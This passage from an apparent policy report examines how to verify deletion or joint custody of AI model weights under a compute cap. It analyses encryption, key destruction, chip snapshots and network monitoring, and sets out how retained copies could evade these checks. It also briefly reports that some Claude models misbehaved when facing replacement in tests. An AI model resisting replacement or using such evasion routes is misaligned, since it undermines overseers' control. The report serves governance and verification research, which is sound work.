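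Developers can still preserve some evidence by hashing their existing storage logs, access records and lists of drives now, and depositing the hashes with someone independent. This wouldn't prove that the records are complete, but it would make any later edits detectable, when there may be a stronger reason to make them.

They could also clear known machines with the random-data erasure test described earlier, then reload the model from ciphertext. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the memory of a whole pod (a group of machines that work closely together) and hours for its drives. The technique is still in early experiments, and it does not address drives that have already left the building.

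Hidden copies will become less of a problem over time, because a copy is worth little once more efficient training lets developers match the model without exceeding the cap. Early encryption is therefore mainly useful for models that developers haven't begun to train.

But many new models are existing models that have been trained further. If the added training is 10 percent of the new total, a plaintext copy of the old model would be only about five weeks behind the new one at the threefold yearly rate, so encrypting every checkpoint of the new run wouldn't help much. For deletion to mean anything, the encrypted history has to go back to the original model, or at least to the point where its training crossed the cap.

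### Which machines and companies the rule must reach

A company that only stores ciphertext needs no supervision, however many copies it has. The rule must cover every place that receives a data key or plaintext weights, including the training clusters, the fine-tuning and compression machines, outside evaluators who hold the weights, and cloud partners that serve the model. It must also cover every checkpoint past the cap and every full model derived from such a checkpoint.

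Partial coverage provides less assurance than it may seem to, because a large cluster holds many complete copies of the weights. In the earlier example, 77 chips were enough to hold one copy. In a cluster of 16,000 chips, that is about 0.5 percent. A developer could encrypt and log everything on the other 99.5 percent and still save the whole model from those 77 chips.

The arithmetic is similar for whole sites. Suppose a model runs at 20 supervised sites, and for each one a rival is 99 percent confident that no copy escaped. If the risks are independent, the rival's overall confidence is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. Adding one unsupervised training cluster, for which the rival is only 80 percent confident, lowers overall confidence to about 65 percent. Raising each supervised site to 99.9 percent would bring it up to only 78 percent, and no further improvement at those sites could raise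 it above 80 percent.

If an unsupervised cluster never had the model and trained something else, or a second company refused to take part, the evidence that this model was deleted is just as strong. But there is less reason to delete it, because the country may still have another model like it. An agreement between governments would therefore need to cover every domestic developer likely to exceed the cap. Before any agreement exists, a single developer can adopt the design and get useful evidence about its own models.

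Encryption can't prevent a developer from training the same model twice, once in front of witnesses and once in secret. With the same program, data and random choices, the two runs could produce nearly identical weights, and the witnesses would see nothing wrong with the run they watched. However, the secret run would need as much computation as the open one, and most proposals for monitoring AI chips are meant to detect large secret training runs.

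### Catching a retained copy in use

Those proposals could also make a hidden copy less useful. Its owner gains nothing from it until someone runs it, which takes chips. If monitoring could reliably detect a forbidden model in use, any periods when its weights were unencrypted would matter less.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that AI chips record what they are training. At random moments, a chip's firmware would save the part of the model in the chip's memory and log a hash of it. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. For each hash, the owner would have to produce the matching weights and a record of the training that led to them. Inspectors could check this record by repeating parts of the training.

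Shavit suggests that the same kind of snapshot could work for deployed models. This gets around the weakness of ordinary hashes noted earlier, because an owner who changed one weight to alter the hash would still have to explain where the altered model came from.

The number of inspections depends on how many chips run the copy. If a fraction *x* of the owner's chips are involved, and each has a 95 percent chance of logging a snapshot in a given month, then the number of inspections needed for a 90 percent chance of catching at least one is

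*n* = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.95*x*)

Shavit calculates that if an owner has 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to make 771 inspections a year to catch a year-long training run of about 10^25 FLOP. By the same formula, catching a retained copy of the weights would take about 240 inspections if the copy ran on 1,000 chips all year, and about 30,000 if it ran on only eight.

Eight H100 chips have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for the 500-gigabyte compressed version of the trillion-parameter model. The draft treaty discussed earlier lets people keep 16 such chips without monitoring, so a careful owner wouldn't risk using a monitored one. Monitoring can limit how widely someone uses a retained copy, which is very useful if the fear is a model doing the work of thousands of researchers, but it can't show that no copy exists. Shavit acknowledges that people could copy the weights from an illegal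 run without being detected and use them on consumer hardware, and leaves that problem to others.

Snapshots also conflict slightly with deletion. The owner has to store the saved weights and intermediate checkpoints to answer inspectors' questions, and each is another copy of the model. The developer could encrypt them under the same wrapping key, but then inspectors would have to finish their audit before the key-destruction ceremony, because nobody could answer questions about the model afterward.

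Network monitoring doesn't require changes to the chips. In Cankaya's design, small devices on the cables leaving each pod hash all the traffic, and the operator keeps the original data. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and both sides repeat the calculations behind them in a sealed room, much like the earlier replay test for the deletion ceremony. If the operator ran a retained copy and attributed its answers to an approved model, rerunning the approved model would not reproduce them. The operator can't leave answers out, because the monitoring devices produce the hashes.

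Automated checks make small samples less of a problem. If one percent of the work is illicit, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding some of it. For the same chance of catching a copy on eight of 100,000 chips, about 37,000 checks would be needed if the copy produced a proportional share of the traffic. That many checks would take a lot of computing but no travel.

Taps would protect the keys less well than the weights. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep hidden channels, such as radio signals or fluctuations on a power line, below kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. A channel that slow poses little threat to terabytes of weights, but it could leak a key almost at once.

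Harack and colleagues describe hardware that would permanently record the fingerprint of every model loaded into its memory and when it was loaded. A retained copy would appear as an entry that nobody could explain. They also propose surprise challenges that a chip could answer in about 50 milliseconds only if the declared model was already in memory. Both ideas are still speculative.

Harack and colleagues also propose a mechanism closer to key destruction, in which hardware would ensure that weights leaving a facility are always encrypted under agreed keys. In a related scheme for weapons, both the developer and the verifier encrypt the model. If each held one of the two keys, either could make the stored copies useless by destroying its key. The paper proposes double encryption to control where a model runs, so using it for deletion is an inference.

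All these methods work best in data centers that inspectors know about. If a copy has already left those data centers, Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for its effects, since a powerful model used in an economy or an army may be hard to hide. They say its use in AI research and cyber operations may be difficult to detect, and a government would probably want a forbidden model most for those two purposes.

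*Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates checking declared computing from finding undeclared computing, and suggests six largely independent layers of evidence for both. Three come from equipment: features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others come from whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Governments could start using the human sources with little preparation, but a determined state could probably get around the equipment until engineers have done much more work on it. The scheme is meant for activities that use thousands of chips for months, so it would not cover a copy of a model's weights on a single server.

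| Proposal | How it could expose a retained copy | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots (Shavit) | The owner can't give a lawful origin for a logged hash | New firmware, a register of chips, a way to check training records | A design with open problems; many chips already sold may not support it |
| Decryption tied to particular chips (Scher and Thiergart) | It wouldn't expose a plaintext copy, but shows where encrypted ones can run | Chips that resist physical attack | Roughly 2–5 years for new chips |
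| Weights confined to monitored data centers (Scher and Thiergart) | Any copy found elsewhere is a violation | Security that holds against the host country | 1–5 years |
| Six layers (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*) | Staff reports, intelligence, or unexplained computing | Protected reporting channels, then taps and sensors | Human sources soon; equipment after more research |
| List of loaded models (Harack and colleagues) | An unexplained fingerprint appears on the list | New secure hardware | Speculative |
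| Network taps and replay (Cankaya) | Approved models can't reproduce the traffic | Taps, sealed audit rooms, shielding | Many parts exist, but nobody has tested the whole |

A limited version could be ready sooner. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash program could cover a few important data centers in about a year, and that wider, more reliable coverage would take one to three years. Cankaya wants a system that governments could install in weeks or months for less than a tenth of the price of the hardware it monitors, although some of its components don't exist yet.

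### Whether an early start is worth the cost

The best argument for starting early is that nobody can create the evidence afterward. Most verification methods can start late, with some loss. If governments install chip monitoring in 2030, it will work for training runs from 2030 on. But if they decide in 2030 to delete a 2027 model, nobody can go back and witness its first checkpoint. Scher and Thiergart list strong security for weights among the few measures that need work well in advance, and warn that it "may be the only chance to monitor inference".

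Arms control offers some support for starting early. Harack and colleagues point out that engineers began developing the equipment for verifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles years before anyone signed it. The case is stronger for weights in one respect, because inspectors who arrived late could still count missiles but could miss exact copies of weights made before encryption began.

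The cost depends on how much of the design a developer adopts. Encrypting checkpoints, keeping keys in HSMs and publishing a daily hash would be cheap, and most of these measures also protect against theft. Suppose they cost 1 percent of a model's training budget, and there is a 5 percent chance that someone will later demand deletion. They are then worth adopting if being able to verify the deletion would be worth at least 20 percent of the training budget. If the developer also trains in confidential mode for another 12 percent of the budget, the total cost is 13 percent and the threshold rises to 2.6 times the budget. A government might well value verification that highly in a crisis, but a company probably wouldn't.

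Outside witnesses are harder to justify to a developer before any agreement exists. They would see sensitive facilities, and inviting a rival government would usually be politically impossible. An independent auditor or a neutral country could attend instead, and a rival might later accept their records, though with less confidence than if it had attended itself.

Developers also have a reason not to encrypt their weights early or keep records of them. If an agreement covers only models whose deletion can be verified, a developer that kept no records can keep its model. An agreement would have to remove that advantage, for example by placing stricter limits on the chips of any developer that can't document its weights.

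The main objection to requiring early encryption is that it binds only those who would have complied anyway. A state that can hide a forbidden model from inspectors can presumably also hide one plaintext checkpoint from the witnesses. It needs to do this only once in several years, the copy fits on a drive, and making it is much easier than running a secret data center.

The objection is correct for the developer-only version and mostly correct for auditable records, since researchers have successfully attacked current chips with cheap equipment. With witnesses and guarded machines, it depends on whether the same abilities defeat both kinds of protection. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the state can both get a copy past the witnesses and run it undetected, and that otherwise each step has an independent 10 percent chance of succeeding. With monitoring alone, the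 chance of successful evasion is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 32.5 percent. Adding the encryption rule lowers it to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.01, or about 26 percent. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the state can do both, and more layers of the same kind wouldn't reduce that risk.

Cankaya argues that such a state still has reason to hesitate. A state that wants to appear compliant is deterred if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain. Deterrence works well against running a copy because the risk of detection accumulates. If each month of use has a 5 percent chance of exposure, the chance over two years is about 71 percent. Taking the copy is a single act, so there is much less opportunity to detect it.

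The objection is weakest if encryption begins before anyone has a reason to cheat. In 2027, a company that expects no demand for deletion has little to gain from keeping an unencrypted spare copy, and a lot to lose if someone steals it. Its government may not be involved. Records from that period are more believable for the same reason that courts tend to trust routine business records more than ones prepared for a trial. Once negotiations seem likely, a prudent government could ask for an unencrypted copy as a precaution, and might not consider this cheating.

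That advantage may not last long, since proposals for caps and for destroying models are already public. It is also probably smaller for a developer with close ties to its military, which could want a spare copy for reasons unrelated to any treaty. A company without such ties would do better to start encrypting with its next large training run than to wait for the one after.

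## Destroying the key or locking it under joint custody

If the weights have been encrypted since the first checkpoint, rival parties could also agree to something milder than destroying the wrapping key. They could split the key into shares, erase the original and keep the model locked until enough of them agree to open it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a broader idea called shared model governance, in which nobody can train or run a model unless all parties agree. Its use as a substitute for deletion is this report's inference.

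Ideally, nobody could run the model or lose it without the others' consent. Secret sharing alone can't guarantee both. If country B can't run the model without country A's shares, A can end everyone's access by burning them, so a veto over use is also a power to delete. For a party with *a* of the *n* shares, where any *k* rebuild the key:

- It can run the model alone if *a* ≥ *k*.
- It can block use, or delete the model for good, if *a* ≥ *n* − *k* + 1, the same number of shares that witnesses to a deletion must see destroyed.

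An HSM could hold the whole key and act only with signed approval from both sides. Each party would have a veto but could not delete the model by destroying its own signing key, because that key could be replaced. However, whoever authorizes the HSM to accept the new signing key could use that power to impersonate the party. Everyone would also have to trust the HSM with the complete key.

### Two shares or seven

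In a 2-of-2 arrangement, country A, where the developer is based, and its rival, country B, each hold one share of the key. Neither can run the model alone, but either can delete it by destroying its share. Accidental loss is also a serious risk. If each share has a 1 percent chance of being lost each year, the chance of losing the model within ten years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent.

A 5-of-7 arrangement tolerates the loss of any two shares, but who can run or delete the model depends on how the shares are divided. If A and B have three each and a neutral country has one, either rival can still block use of the model or delete it alone, as in the 2-of-2 case. If A and B have two each and three neutral countries have one each, neither rival can delete the model alone, but either can run it over the other's objection if all three neutral countries help.

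| Arrangement | Who can run the model | Who can block or delete it | If A leaves with its shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | A and B together | A or B alone | Nobody can run it; B can delete it |
| 5-of-7, held 3–3–1 | A and B together | A or B alone | Nobody can run it; B can delete it |
| 5-of-7, held 2–2–1–1–1 | Any group with five shares | Any group with three shares | B and the neutral countries can run it; B and one of them can delete it |

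B would probably insist on one of the first two arrangements. If A left the agreement, it could withhold its key shares and demand something for their return, but B could end the bargaining by destroying its own shares.

Where the shares are kept also matters, because A may be able to seize a share that a neutral country's officer keeps in A's capital. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which considers threshold custody for identity records in China, makes the related point that when the state appoints the shareholders, their independence is "institutional, not mathematical". It also lists key rotation, recovery and getting enough shareholders together among the drawbacks.

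A could also make the model unrecoverable by erasing all the ciphertext, so each party should store a copy, which is harmless without the key. The parties would need equipment they all trust. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that rivals could jointly develop HSM interfaces for protecting models, and ways for third parties to check that weights are secure without seeing them.

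Splitting the weights would be less secure than splitting the key. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), Martic and colleagues proposed giving one party some of a network's layers and another party the rest, so that both must take part whenever the model runs. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which a monitored data center runs one crucial layer. But a party with most of the layers can try to retrain the missing ones, which Martic and colleagues call the problem of model completion, whereas a party with four shares of a 5-of-7 key learns nothing about the key.

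### The case for destroying the key

Joint custody carries a risk of failure for as long as the model is dangerous, through changes of government and turnover among the guards, whereas destroying the key ends that risk in a day. If there is a 3 percent chance each year that somebody steals, seizes or bargains for enough shares to reconstruct the key, the chance that custody fails within ten years is about 26 percent.

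Destroying the key also prevents a quick return to the forbidden model. Under joint custody, a state that obtained enough key shares could run the model the same day, but if the key had been destroyed, it would have to train the model again. Retraining a model that took 10^26 FLOP would occupy 10,000 H100 chips for about four months at the speed the draft treaty assumes, which is roughly the notice of withdrawal that Finke recommends.

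If the lock on a model were broken, the model could quickly return to use and would be hard to contain. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a small cluster. Governments would then have to monitor every place that could run the model.

### The case for custody

Destroying a key is irreversible, whereas the holders of a locked key can still destroy it later. This favors custody, because governments could be wrong about how dangerous a model is, or the agreement could collapse and leave a country wanting the model for its defense. People had a similar argument, with much less at stake, about keeping the 2010 DNSSEC key to rescue stranded devices. But the harm from a model that escapes custody may also be irreversible, which favors destroying the key.

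A developer might also agree to joint custody sooner than to deletion, because it would lose the use of an expensive asset but might later get it back. If deletion would take a year to negotiate and custody a month, custody would take the model out of service eleven months earlier.

The model may also be needed as evidence. If it contributed to a disaster, investigators might want to know what it would have done with slightly different instructions, which can't be learned from logs. In *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, Ku and Siddiqui (2026) tested whether a replacement model could stand in for a retired one. They gave 50 approve-or-decline cases to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and to the replacement recommended by a company that hosted it. The two models disagreed on 19 cases, or 38 percent. Some of the gap may come from different settings, since the replacement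 was allowed longer answers. But repeating a question to the same model rarely changed its decision, so the replacement would have been a poor guide to what the original would have done.

Safety researchers have a similar interest in old models. They could run many tests before a model is deleted, but couldn't test for anything they thought of afterward. Joint custody would let them run those later tests, but each time the custodians unlock the model, they release a data key that could leak.

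### Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it had released, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors".

Anthropic gave four reasons for concern about retiring models. In tests, some Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Some users value particular models, and researchers still have much to learn from old ones. The most speculative reason was that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences. In its published guidance for Claude, Anthropic calls the model's moral status "deeply uncertain". People who take that possibility seriously have a reason to prefer that a model be locked away rather than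 deleted.

Anthropic has since gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and, on request, to developers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It did not promise the same for other models. In early December 2026, its *Model deprecations* page still listed the preservation commitment and included Anthropic's hope to make past models public again. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the original promise as going beyond anything seen at other labs.

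Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights makes no exception for a treaty or court order, though either would presumably override it. Joint custody would let Anthropic keep the commitment literally, since the weights would survive, but it couldn't bring a model back without a rival government's consent. The commitment also doesn't cover encryption of the weights, which both joint custody and key destruction would require.

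### What inspectors must check afterward

Destroying the key and locking it under joint custody both fail if someone has already copied the weights or a key. Barnett considers the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, partly because even tamper-proof logs might not show that someone extracted the weights by measuring the hardware's physical behavior. Barnett therefore recommends at least monitoring what the developer runs and watching for leaks.

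Once the keys are destroyed, inspectors can stop watching them and concentrate on finding earlier copies in use. Under joint custody, inspectors have to search for those copies and also regularly confirm that each holder still has its share, inspect the seals, and witness every replacement of a device, officer or share.

Joint custody also makes violations harder to attribute. If a model turns up in use after its key was destroyed, the likely explanations are an earlier copy or a new training run, so the main suspects are on the developer's side. With joint custody, somebody may also have broken the custody, and B becomes a suspect too because it held some of the key shares.

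### How long destruction matters

Destroying a key delays the model's return by as long as it takes to train an equally capable one. That delay shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score *C* and related it to training computation *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* rises as methods improve. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, each trained with one set of methods. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of

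e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

After two years, retraining to the same capability would take about 1/36 of the original computation. Training that originally took four months on 10,000 chips would take about three days on the same chips.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. Values from the three Llama families ranged from 1 to 50, mostly because their estimates of *k* differed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gain at roughly two to six times a year. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is about ten, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* measures how quickly later developers match a capability that already exists, which is closer to retraining a deleted model. Its analysis gives 16 to 60 times a year, though its overall estimate is about 20.

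| Yearly gain | Basis | Computation needed after two years | Time until a 10^26 FLOP model fits under a 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1/4 | 6.6 years |
| 3× | Estimate used in the draft treaty | 1/9 | 4.2 years |
| 6× | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 1/36 | 2.6 years |
| 10× | Best guess of Epoch AI | 1/100 | 2.0 years |
| 20× | Overall estimate in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | 1/400 | 1.5 years |

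All these projections assume that past progress continues, and that whoever retrains the model has good data and up-to-date methods. They also count the model as recovered once a new one matches its benchmark score, although the new model could have different strengths.

Two further assumptions matter more for a deleted model. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, so a developer that trained on an archive of the deleted model's outputs might need much less computation than the estimate implies. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 came from two innovations that help more in larger training runs. If future innovations are similar, a cap that keeps runs small would also slow the efficiency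 gains that weaken the cap. The evidence comes from experiments far smaller than frontier training, so treaty drafters shouldn't rely on this effect.

A fixed cap can't prevent retraining for long. At the sixfold rate, a developer could legally rebuild a 10^26 FLOP model under a 10^24 cap after about two years and seven months. From then on, the cap would have to fall sixfold every year. After three years, rebuilding the model would take about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, could do that in eleven months, though it only has enough memory to train a model of about 90 billion parameters in the usual way, which may or may not be enough. The agreement would therefore have to lower its monitoring threshold as well as its cap, and every reduction would bring more small clusters under inspection. Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, expects that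 governments would also need to restrict some AI research.

A limit on capability wouldn't need to fall in this way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. But as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from later reinforcement learning. Inspectors also can't determine it by counting chips, so a limit based on it could supplement a compute cap but not replace one.

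Falling training costs also limit how long governments can use custody to put off deciding whether to destroy the key. If they locked it immediately and destroyed it after two years of talks, they would still remove the fastest way to recover the model, but at the sixfold rate retraining would by then take days instead of months. Governments that want destruction to set the model's owner back by months have to decide early. They could agree in advance on a date when the holders will destroy their shares unless A and B both vote to keep them. In a 2-of-2 arrangement, B could enforce that date by destroying its own share.
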